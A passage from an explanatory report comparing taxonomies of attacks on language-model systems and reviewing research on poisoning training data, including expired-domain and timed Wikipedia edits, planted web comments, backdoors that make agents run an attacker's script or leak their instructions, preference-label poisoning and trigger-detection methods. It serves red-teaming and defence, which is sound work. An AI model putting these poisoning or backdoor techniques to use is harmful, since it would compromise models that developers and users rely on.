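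The journal version also classifies some attacks inconsistently. For example, Verma and colleagues list Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning web-scale training data under both infusion and training attacks, and discuss it in both sections. Carlini and colleagues worked out how Wikipedia's snapshots are made, and could predict when the process would copy a given page. A malicious edit would only have to survive until then to enter datasets built from the snapshot.

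It belongs under training by their own definitions, because infusion concerns material that a model reads in its context during use, and Carlini and colleagues studied training data. The two are easy to confuse because one web page can serve both purposes. A developer may collect the page for pretraining, and a chatbot may retrieve it a year later. But these are different entry points, and deleting the page would not repair a model that had already trained on it.

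The other inconsistency is in how Verma and colleagues classify attacks that alter activations or corrupt the tokenizer. They call this an "online training time attack" when describing the attack surface, but place it one level lower, under inference, in their table of capabilities and their section on inference attacks. Inference fits better, since they define inference attacks as those that don't involve retraining and describe the tokenizer attacks as training-free.

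The taxonomy has a smaller inconsistency about tools. The table of capabilities puts compromised external tools under infusion, but a passage on function calls puts compromised functions under direct attacks. A red team using the taxonomy would have to settle all three cases before dividing up its work. Otherwise two groups might test the same tool, or each might assume the other was testing web pages.

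### Early entry without special access

The Wikipedia case also shows that an earlier entry point does not always require more access. Data collection is the earliest stage of the lifecycle, and members of the public can contribute text to it by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page. They need no account with the developer, cannot see its code or weights, and may not know which developers will collect their text.

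Verma and colleagues argue that a state is more likely to succeed at this attack than a rival stock trader or a hostile journalist, because the attack takes long planning and technical expertise. They may be right, but their argument is about skill and patience, not access, which is what the system permits a person to do. Nearly everyone has the same access here. The distinction matters for defence because a developer can reduce access by collecting data from fewer sources, but cannot make its adversaries less skilled or less patient.

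Their description of training attacks has the same problem. They write that these attacks require access to the model's internals, but then describe a large group of data-poisoning attacks as needing no direct access to the model. The top level therefore includes both an engineer who can rewrite the training code and an outsider whose blog ends up in the dataset.

Fine-tuning services are another exception, a training-stage entry point that developers deliberately sell to the public. Any paying customer could upload harmful examples without seeing the weights, and Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. This entry point has a narrower reach than a poisoned web page because the upload changes only the customer's own copy of the model.

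Annotators are in a similar position, although Verma and colleagues leave them out of their diagram. An annotator may compare answers through a web form, with no more technical access than a customer using a chat window.

Other exceptions occur at the latest stage of the lifecycle but require some of the greatest access anyone can have. For example, an engineer who runs the developer's servers could change the hosted model's activations while it answers the retailer's customers.

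Verma and colleagues present the order as a tendency, saying that capabilities "typically" correlate with expertise and resources. Using it as a list of priorities is risky. If the retailer tested from the lowest level upwards and ran out of time, it would leave its fine-tuning data untested, on the assumption that training attacks are the work of insiders and states. But if it plans to fine-tune on customers' emails, any customer can contribute training data by writing to it.

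### Stage and access as separate axes

The table below separates the stage at which an attacker gets in from the access the attacker has, because this is clearer than combining them. Rows run from the earliest stage to the latest, and columns run from the least access to the most. An attack's row shows the stage where the attacker's material first enters, and its column shows the highest level of access to the target that the attack requires.

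| Stage of entry | Public access: can submit or publish text | Customer access: can also use an API or upload training examples | White-box access: can see or change weights and internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Editing a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot | | |
| Training and fine-tuning | | Uploading harmful examples to a fine-tuning service | |
| Packaging and distribution | | | Passing on an open-weight model with a corrupted tokenizer |
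| Deployment | Hiding instructions on a web page that a chatbot retrieves | Recovering token probabilities through logit bias | Changing a hosted model's activations while it runs |

Attacks that enter earlier in the lifecycle do not always need more access. If they did, the attacks in the table would lie roughly along a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, but the Wikipedia edit is at the top left and the change to a hosted model's activations is at the bottom right. The access needed for the three attacks in the deployment row ranges from the ability to publish a web page, which almost anyone has, to control over the developer's servers. A transparent jailbreak would also go at the bottom right, because it enters through the chat window but preparing it requires the target's weights. The table shows both the entry point and the access needed, whereas the label "training attack"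 does not show where the message enters.

An attacker's level of access and the lifecycle stages open to attack can change independently. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it previously only hosted, anyone can gain white-box access to that model, but its lifecycle stages don't change. Fine-tuning a model on customers' emails adds a stage of entry without changing the customers' access.

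The column shows who could carry out an attack, and so whom a red team should imitate. Verma and colleagues recommend, for example, that journalists, ethicists and legal scholars test the application by hand while programmers work through the API. The row shows which organisation can act at the entry point and what it would have to fix.

A defender's access also limits which defences it can use. Verma and colleagues separate defences placed around a model, such as filters on its input and output, from those that change the model itself. The retailer has only API access, but it can still install filters. Training a model to resist attacks generally requires its weights, so the developer has to do this for a hosted model. An attacker who enters through pretraining data may have less access to the model than the retailer does and still cause a problem that the retailer cannot fix.

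An empty cell means only that none of these six attacks belongs there. For example, a dishonest employee of the developer could add poisoned documents during data collection, and that attack would go in the top right cell. A member of the public might influence training by rating answers, if the developer later trains on those ratings. The packaging row has few entries partly because Verma and colleagues exclude malware hidden on AI development platforms. A red team that relied on their taxonomy alone would therefore have little guidance on downloaded model files.

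The columns simplify access by treating it as a single quantity. A Wikipedia editor can change training data without learning anything about the model, whereas token probabilities can teach a customer a great deal about a model they have no way to change. A red team that needs more detail could record separately what an attacker can read, query and change. For the Wikipedia editor, it would record "change" for a small part of the training data, and "query" only if the editor can also use the finished model.

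## How finely to divide the lifecycle

Published schemes for sorting attacks by lifecycle stage range from two stages to 32. A two-stage scheme is quick to apply, but it can group problems that need different fixes. Using 32 stages keeps those problems separate but requires more analysis and leads to more disputes about where an attack belongs.

Three attacks help to compare the schemes. In the first, someone plants false text on a web page that a developer collects for pretraining. In the second, someone alters an open-weight model's weights to hide a backdoor, then passes the model on. In the third, a customer hides an instruction in an email to the retailer's support assistant.

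### Two, three, eight and 32 stages

Vassilev and colleagues make one major division, between attacks on training and attacks on the deployed model. Training includes pretraining and fine-tuning. Deployment includes everything that happens while the model answers requests, such as retrieval and tool use. They wrote their taxonomy for NIST to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. The stage is only one of five things they record about an attack, so it does not need to be detailed.

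In this scheme, the web page is data poisoning during training, and the email is indirect prompt injection during deployment. The altered file is harder to place because the attacker may never have touched the training run. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless discuss maliciously built models under training-time attacks, and again in a section on the supply chain (the data, models and software that an organisation gets from others). That section covers both poisoned data and poisoned models, although their index lists only model poisoning under supply chain.

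Vassilev and colleagues also cover only supply-chain attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, not those that exploit weaknesses AI systems inherit from ordinary software, such as reliance on other people's code. The NIST taxonomy includes altered weights but omits malware that runs when someone opens a model file, so it has much the same gap as the Verma taxonomy.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) divides the lifecycle into three phases. The first two are training and inference, when the model processes an input and produces an answer. The third, which contains denial-of-service attacks and attacks on watermarks (hidden patterns that identify text as machine-made), is called "service deployment" in one place and "availability and integrity attacks" in another. The second name describes what the attacker wants to damage rather than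 a period in the system's life, so the phases don't all follow the same principle. The survey is a tutorial and groups the attacks within each phase by method.

Xu and Parhi place some attacks at lifecycle stages that are misleading for a defender. For example, they list PoisonedRAG under training, although it does not change the model's weights. The attacker plants documents in the collection that a retrieval system searches. TrustRAG, a defence they describe, works on the documents. It groups them to filter out planted text, then uses the model's own knowledge to resolve contradictions.

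The poisoned web page fits their training phase better, but the page's owner doesn't match their description of the attacker. They write that attackers who poison training data need full access to the dataset, but the owner of a web page controls only that page.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang avoid the problem with PoisonedRAG by making retrieval and memory a separate stage. Their other seven stages are data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They want developers to be able to say where an attack arose, which trust boundary failed, what authority the model had and how defences should work together. They intend their summary of the stages as a checklist for examining systems, not a complete catalogue of research.

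Only the first four of these stages follow one another in time. A single email can pass through retrieval, inference and a tool call within seconds, while maintenance continues in the background. The later stages are more like parts of a running system than periods in its life. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recognise this by calling their scheme a taxonomy of both the lifecycle and the "application stack", the layers of software around a model.

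In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed of the four schemes, with 32 stages in four layers. They argue that earlier schemes combined activities that face different attackers because they followed engineers' workflows or regulators' categories.

| Layer | Stages |
|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing, preprocessing, versioning, annotation, synthetic data, provenance and integrity |
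| Model (9) | Acquisition, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, alignment, optimisation, evaluation, packaging, signing, red teaming |
| Distribution (5) | Registry, distribution, dependencies, updates, bill of materials and model provenance |
| Application (12) | Serving, inference, orchestration, vector store, retrieval, monitoring, output filtering, feedback collection, multiple models, input validation, agency and permission control, decommissioning |

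Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that lets a recipient check whether a file has changed. Optimisation includes compressing a trained model so that it needs less computing power. A bill of materials lists a model's components and where they came from. Batzolis and colleagues introduce 13 of the 32 as separate stages, although the activities, such as red teaming, are familiar.

Some entry points affect many stages at once, so Batzolis and colleagues add 12 operational functions that run alongside the pipeline. In their example, an attacker who takes over the software that automatically builds and releases new versions could insert a poisoned model, falsify records to show that it passed its tests, switch off the safeguards and suppress the alerts. Assigning this attack to a single stage would understate it. They also add nine governance categories, which brings the full model to 53 units.

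### When to start a new stage

Batzolis and colleagues look for changes in who could attack (the threat actors), what they could read or tamper with (the exposed artefacts) and how they could reach it (the access model, which includes logins and privileges). A change in any of these justifies a new stage if it materially alters the security concerns. They describe this test as a guiding heuristic, not a formal procedure.

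The worked example by Batzolis and colleagues separates instruction tuning from preference training, which they call alignment. In instruction tuning, the likely attackers are the people who curate the examples, and the exposed artefacts are pairs of requests and answers. In preference training, the likely attackers are the people who compare answers or train the reward model, and they can corrupt the comparisons or put a backdoor in the reward model. Batzolis and colleagues conclude that the attackers, artefacts and access all differ between the two stages, but they don't explain how access differs. One plausible difference is that a curator can submit new text, while an annotator may only be able to choose between two answers.

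Two attacks that Xu and Parhi describe show why this separation could help a defender. In Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker adds instruction-tuning examples whose answers follow an instruction that is not in the request. The attack's inventors found that filtering out low-quality examples was an effective defence. In RankPoison, the attacker swaps the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on selected pairs of answers, without adding any text to them, so that the finished model gives longer answers when it sees a trigger.

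A filter for badly written answers would find little in the second case, because the answers have not changed. The RankPoison paper suggested removing suspicious comparisons, but warned that this might damage the model's safety training. Xu and Parhi put both attacks in the same group within the training phase, so a developer who read only the group's name would not know that the two call for different checks.

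The criterion can also separate two things that the retailer's assistant reads, its help pages and its customers' emails.

- The threat actors differ because editing a help page requires a staff account, while anyone with an email address can write to the retailer.
- The artefacts differ because a help page can affect every conversation that retrieves it, while an email normally affects one customer's case.
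- The access differs because editors log in and leave a record of their changes, while customers can write without an account.

The defences differ too. The retailer can have a second employee approve changes to help pages, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. It can't approve customers before they write, so it has to limit what the assistant may do after reading an email. By this test, help pages and emails belong in separate stages.

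However, Batzolis and colleagues have no stage for reading emails. The help pages fit their vector store and retrieval stages, while the email probably belongs under inference, where they put prompt injection. Their criterion could therefore produce more than 32 stages if applied consistently. They acknowledge that some of their stages may be too broad where researchers have published little.

Knowing when to stop dividing is also hard. Batzolis and colleagues separate serving, which runs the model on servers, from inference, although the same users could attack both. They do so because the artefacts differ. An attack on serving targets the servers' configuration, while an attack on inference targets requests and answers. By similar reasoning, the retailer could separate an email's text from an attached image, since a text filter can't read words in a picture. That difference may matter to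 one retailer but be irrelevant to another whose assistant never opens attachments.

Batzolis and colleagues give two different counts when explaining how they derived their 12 operational functions. They first say that six appeared in at least two of their three main sources, and later say seven. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat the exact totals as findings, but it doesn't affect whether the functions are useful.

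### Lists of tactics, risks and components

Some widely used schemes do not start from the lifecycle. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, groups attacks by the attacker's aim. MITRE calls these aims tactics and the ways of achieving them techniques. *MITRE ATLAS*, an independent set of notes, lists 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence and exfiltration (taking data out).

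A list of tactics can show how an attacker moves through a system. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, describes attackers who move between parts of an AI environment, such as a model registry, a vector database or a training pipeline. Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password, finds the developer's model registry and replaces a file there. A lifecycle scheme records where the file changed, while a list of tactics also records how the intruder got from the password to the registry. Security staff need to know that route to notice the next intruder in time.

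The tactics are less precise for planning by access. MITRE D3FEND puts everything from full knowledge of a model's internals to ordinary use of a product under one tactic, *AI Model Access*, along with access to the physical place where a system collects its data. The Verma taxonomy spreads such differences across five levels.

ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that its maintainers have moved to monthly releases. A phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with a focus on language models and agents. The maintainers also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. A red team that plans its tests from ATLAS should record which release it used, because an attack missing from its plan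 may not have been listed yet.

OWASP's 2025 list of the most important risks for language model applications includes prompt injection, supply-chain weaknesses, and data and model poisoning. OWASP has a separate list for agentic applications, in which a model plans and carries out tasks with tools. Such lists are useful for drawing a development team's attention to common problems, but their headings mix different kinds of problem. For example, prompt injection is a way to attack a system, whereas excessive agency, also on the 2025 list, is a design fault in which the model has more power than it needs.

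Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) links risks to the components of a system. According to Batzolis and colleagues, it covers 15 risks and distinguishes organisations that create models from those that consume them. Version 2.0 added concerns about agents. The distinction between creators and consumers suits the retailer, which can change its own software but not the developer's training pipeline.

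The table below shows where the three attacks fall in each scheme. The ATLAS entries are based on the attacker's immediate aim, and another analyst might choose different tactics.

| Scheme | Poisoned web page in a training corpus | Tampered model file | Instruction hidden in an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages (NIST) | Training: data poisoning | Training: model poisoning through the supply chain | Deployment: indirect prompt injection |
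| Three phases | Training: attacks on training data | Training: attacks on weights | Inference: prompt injection |
| Eight stages | Data collection | Packaging and supply chain | Retrieval and memory |
| 32 stages | Data sourcing | Between packaging and distribution for the developer; acquisition for a company that downloads the file | Inference |
| Attacker tactics (ATLAS) | Resource development, then persistence | Initial access, then persistence | Execution, then impact |
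| Application risks (OWASP, 2025) | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain | Prompt injection |
| Agentic risks (OWASP) | No heading of its own | Agentic supply chain | Agent goal hijack |
| Components and risks (SAIF) | Data poisoning | Model source tampering | Prompt injection |

The lifecycle schemes largely agree about the web page and disagree most about the model file. Vassilev and colleagues and Xu and Parhi associate the file with training because the attack changes the weights, which training normally sets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang associate it with packaging because that is where the file becomes something people can exchange. If the attacker altered a finished model, packaging or distribution is the more accurate entry point, because even a perfect check of the developer's training data would not have stopped the attack.

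### What finer stages gain and cost

The model file is also the clearest case for finer stages. Suppose the retailer replaces its hosted model with one it downloads, and checks the developer's signature on the file. The check can detect changes made after signing, but not a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed the file in good faith. The third problem is a stolen signing key, which would let the thief make a false file look genuine. If all three problems go under "training", a retailer that has only checked a signature could believe it has dealt with the whole category.

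Dividing the lifecycle more finely can also cover entry points that a shorter list omits. Batzolis and colleagues include decommissioning partly because attackers can claim the names of retired models. If a developer removes a model from a public site and someone else registers the same name, software that still downloads the model by name could receive the attacker's file. None of the three coarser schemes has a stage for retiring a model, so a team using one of them would have to think of this attack on its own.

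A scheme with few stages can still distinguish between defences within them. NIST uses a single training phase, but in NIST's report Vassilev and colleagues name instruction tuning and human feedback as separate targets for poisoning. They recommend checking downloaded training data against cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change when the data changes, and they discuss other methods for finding backdoors in weights. For defences against direct prompting, they use a more detailed map that separates pretraining, post-training, evaluation and deployment. Batzolis and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the single phase prevents NIST from distinguishing annotation, alignment and distribution, because the report's text supplies most of the detail that the phase leaves out.

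The evidence that 32 stages work better in practice is thin. Batzolis and colleagues map three kinds of attack onto their stages, but they call these mappings illustrations, not empirical validation. The first is a set of 2024 attacks on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, that exploited serialisation, the process of turning a model into a file and back. Batzolis and colleagues argue that two-phase schemes obscure which trust boundary the attackers breached, yet they assign the attacks to five stages, from 2.7 to 3.2, including red teaming. That range is narrower than "training", but it doesn't identify a single trust boundary either.

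Batzolis and colleagues' second example, reward model poisoning, makes a better case because it points to one stage (alignment) and to a check on preference data. They assign their third example, attacks that exploit an agent's tools, to agency and permission control, which they say no framework they reviewed treats as a separate stage. Their comparison does not include the survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, which has a stage for tool and agent execution. For these attacks, a scheme with eight stages gives much the same guidance as one with 32.

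A more convincing test would give two teams the same system and different schemes, then compare the weaknesses they found and the time they took. Batzolis and colleagues do not report such a test, but they plan a companion study that will map published security concerns onto their stages. This mapping could reveal missing or redundant stages, but it would not show whether the extra detail helps a team find more weaknesses.

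The time required is easier to estimate. If the retailer's staff needed half a day to examine each stage, two stages would take one day, eight would take four, 32 would take 16, and all 53 units would take more than five working weeks. Splitting stages also creates more places where no team may be clearly responsible. For example, Batzolis and colleagues divide the route by which users' feedback enters the training data among feedback collection, data sourcing and an operational function for human feedback. Three teams could each check their own part without anyone testing the whole route.

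Batzolis and colleagues accept that their model is complex and suggest adopting it gradually. An organisation would begin with the four layers and the points where responsibility passes between them. It would then add the 13 newly separated stages, and move to the full model as its security work matures. This reduces the initial effort, but every organisation would add the same stages in the same order, including any it can do nothing about.

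The retailer would do better to divide the lifecycle unevenly. It can't inspect the annotation or pretraining of a hosted model, so one heading, "the model as supplied", would be enough, with a list of questions for the developer. It controls its help pages, email inbox, refund function and the tickets it uses for fine-tuning, and should examine each separately. The developer would use many headings for training and perhaps one for each kind of customer application.

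A stage is worth splitting if the two halves would need different testers or different fixes. Different attackers and artefacts are good signs that they would, but aren't conclusive. If the same engineer would run the same tests and recommend the same repair, one heading is enough. The retailer should still record which stages it has merged, because Batzolis and colleagues warn that skipping a stage means accepting the risk it was meant to address, and because the number of stages affects any coverage figure calculated from them.

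## Entry through training data

An attacker who enters through training data plants text or labels that a developer later trains on. The three main targets are the pretraining corpus, instruction-tuning examples and preference labels. Almost anyone can write something that ends up in a pretraining corpus, while far fewer people can supply examples or labels. A developer can also vet a contractor's labels much more thoroughly than text from the web.

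The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Some attackers, such as a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products to everyone, have no use for a trigger.

### How outsiders reach a pretraining corpus

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change a dataset and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get material into one. They began with datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing copies. Some of the domain names expire before users download the images, so anyone can buy one and serve different images. In 2023, an attacker could have gained control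 of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, for $60.

The researchers bought several expired domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of the dataset with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The attack changed how the model classified the targeted image in 60 per cent of cases. They looked for signs that someone had already used this method and found none.

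An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order, so the attacker can predict to the minute when an article will be copied. Editors usually need a few minutes to undo vandalism, so a well-timed edit can enter the snapshot before they remove it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate that an attacker could change at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so the attacker could have poisoned about 0.28 per cent of that data.

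Other datasets depend less on Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the more recent Dolma 3, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied poisoning through comments on other people's web pages, a route that reaches many more sites. To avoid spamming real sites, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters and estimated three proportions.

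- About 3.4 per cent of some 182,000 sampled pages had comments.
- Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- Of the pages that still contained them, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page puts poison into the corpus. The same method ruled out advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from web pages.

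### What pretraining poison does to the finished model

Getting text into a corpus is only useful to an attacker if the finished model still shows the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean instruction and preference data. They tried four attacks, each in separate models:

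- Gibberish: the model produces nonsense when it sees a trigger. This survived the later training, and some models gave nonsense in response to every triggered prompt.
- Prompt theft: the model repeats its confidential instructions when it sees a trigger. This survived too, and in models with more than a billion parameters it revealed more than a handwritten attack on clean models did.
- Jailbreak: the model answers harmful requests when it sees a trigger. This had no measurable effect on safety after the later training.
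- False beliefs: the model prefers a chosen product or asserts a chosen falsehood to every user, without a trigger. This survived.

The failed jailbreak is weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors. The trigger often made the model's answers incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too limited to learn the behaviour. The gibberish attack was much easier to plant and still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned.

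These percentages made the attack look harder against large models, which train on more data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens of poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others trained on half or twice that amount. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

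At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. A larger corpus therefore didn't dilute the poison enough to protect the model.

The backdoor in this experiment made the model produce gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during pretraining. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. They also found that a backdoor that switched a model from English to German depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this second backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour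 needs more documents.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

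The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type during normal work.

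The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts with prose documents and file paths, and on 3.2 per cent with sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of replies but leaves a false belief uncorrected, though they did not test this directly. The rare string was much less effective, at 10.5 per cent even with prose documents. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

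The researchers used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250, to get the result of 92.7 per cent. When they used only 2,500, they tested the rare string alone, in a single training run, and the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. They did not test 2,500 documents with file paths.

The effect of model size is also unclear. In the experiment with prose and file paths, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences for one company over a rival, found instead that smaller models kept more of the effect after instruction tuning. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison at 0.1 per cent shifted preferences by 19 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after instruction tuning. The two teams planted different behaviour and used different later training,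 so the results do not show whether larger models are generally more vulnerable.

Combining the 250 documents with the 0.13 per cent chance of getting a comment into the corpus shows that the attack is plausible, but doesn't reliably estimate how many pages an attacker would need to try. The calculation gives about 190,000 pages if the attacker chooses them at random, or about 6,300 if the attacker skips pages without comments. However, the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poison. Real sites may also block automated comments, which a simulation on saved pages could not measure.

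### Instruction examples

Instruction examples can come from the developer's staff, outside contractors and sometimes users whose conversations the developer reuses, as the retailer does with its customers' tickets. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, but that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

An attacker who succeeds in poisoning instruction data directly teaches the model how to answer requests, and less training on clean data follows that might remove the effect. Souly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction data of T5, an older Google model. As few as 100 examples made it treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. An attacker could, for instance, make a system that sorts customer reviews treat a rival's product name as negative.

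Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. Adding more clean examples is therefore a poor defence. The Llama model still refused when the researchers used a string that resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close to guessing the trigger would have seen nothing unusual.

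A red team has better options here than with a web corpus, because people can read a meaningful share of the data. With the developer's consent, it could submit marked examples through a contractor's account and see whether reviewers notice them. It could also search for rare phrases that appear in several examples and compare the answers that follow. In the Llama experiment, this comparison would have exposed a phrase that reliably turned refusals into harmful answers. A trigger based on a topic or writing style would be harder to find this way.

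### Preference labels

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback. A malicious annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to the end of each, and marks the harmful answer as the better one. Training then rewards the model for complying whenever the word appears. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and get a harmful answer, while the model still refuses everyone else.

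This gives an annotator much more influence than a single bad label would suggest, but it depends on the annotator both writing the requests and judging the answers. If a developer gives these tasks to different people, a dishonest judge has no direct way to insert a secret word. The judge could still switch labels on existing text, as in the RankPoison attack.

A red team can test whether the developer would notice poisoned preference labels. With consent, it can take over a few annotator accounts, mark the worse answer as better on requests that share a harmless, unusual word, and see whether anyone investigates. The developer has a better chance of noticing if several annotators judge the same pairs, because an attacker with one account will repeatedly disagree with the others. Several attackers working together could defeat that check, so the red team should vary the number of accounts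 it uses.

### Why prompting the finished model is a weak test

Sending the finished model many prompts and watching for strange behaviour is unlikely to reveal a backdoor triggered by a random sequence of tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 100,000^3, or 10^15, possible triggers. A team that sends a million prompts, each with 1,000 positions where a three-token sequence could begin, tries at most 10^9 of them, so its chance of including the trigger is at most one in a million.

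Real triggers are not random, which can improve those odds considerably. An attacker needs a trigger that somebody will supply, so it may be an ordinary word or name. In the experiment with file paths, the backdoor worked almost equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. A tester who gave the agent realistic tasks from that company could have set off the backdoor without knowing it existed. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), moving the trigger within a prompt had a negligible effect, so testers may be able to put each candidate in the same place.

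The search is also harder than the calculation suggests because a trigger need not be a single string and may not work every time. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is split into pieces across a conversation, or is the act of fine-tuning the model. On about nine in ten prompts with the rare string, the command-line agent never issued the attacker's command in 32 attempts, so a team that tried the right string once would probably have ruled it out.

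The tester also has to recognise the result. Gibberish is easy to spot, but an answer that slightly favours one company's products looks ordinary. To detect that preference, the tester would have to compare many answers with those of a clean model.

### Searching with access to weights or data

Access to a model's weights can greatly narrow the search for a planted trigger. Rando and colleagues ran a competition in 2024 in which teams looked for triggers in five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The organisers had planted a different trigger in each version through preference training. The vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows around 3 × 10^22 five-token sequences.

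The winning team compared the models' embeddings of each token. All five models came from the same base model, so a token whose embedding had changed unusually in one of them was likely to be part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, this left 33 to 62 candidate tokens, which can form at most about 900 million five-token sequences per model. The team then changed one token at a time and kept any change that made the model's answers more harmful, as measured by a separate reward model.

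The runner-up used a similar comparison and recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A red team can therefore show that a model has a dangerous weakness without finding the attacker's trigger, and finding a harmful string doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model.

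The competition was easier than a real investigation. The organisers poisoned 25 per cent of the preference data to make the backdoors strong, and they gave hints about the triggers. Both leading methods also needed closely related models for comparison, which a real investigator may not have.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to rank possible trigger tokens from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In tests on two small model families, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when the attacker adapted by leaving some layers unchanged and hiding this with random noise, the method found none of the 16 backdoors, which still worked.

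Another approach uses models' tendency to memorise training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get a suspect model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, then look for the unusual patterns that triggers cause in its attention and output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this research as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

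A trigger defined by meaning may leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a series of novels. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one mentioned the series, and even that text would not have set off the backdoor. The test covered only free sampling, which is one part of the scanner's approach.

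Some detectors examine each input as the model processes it, without trying to reconstruct the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.987 to 0.992 for a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of triggered and clean inputs. Methods that rely on the model's activations did worse on a context-dependent trigger. Such a detector can help during deployment, but in a test it can catch a backdoor only if someone supplies the trigger.

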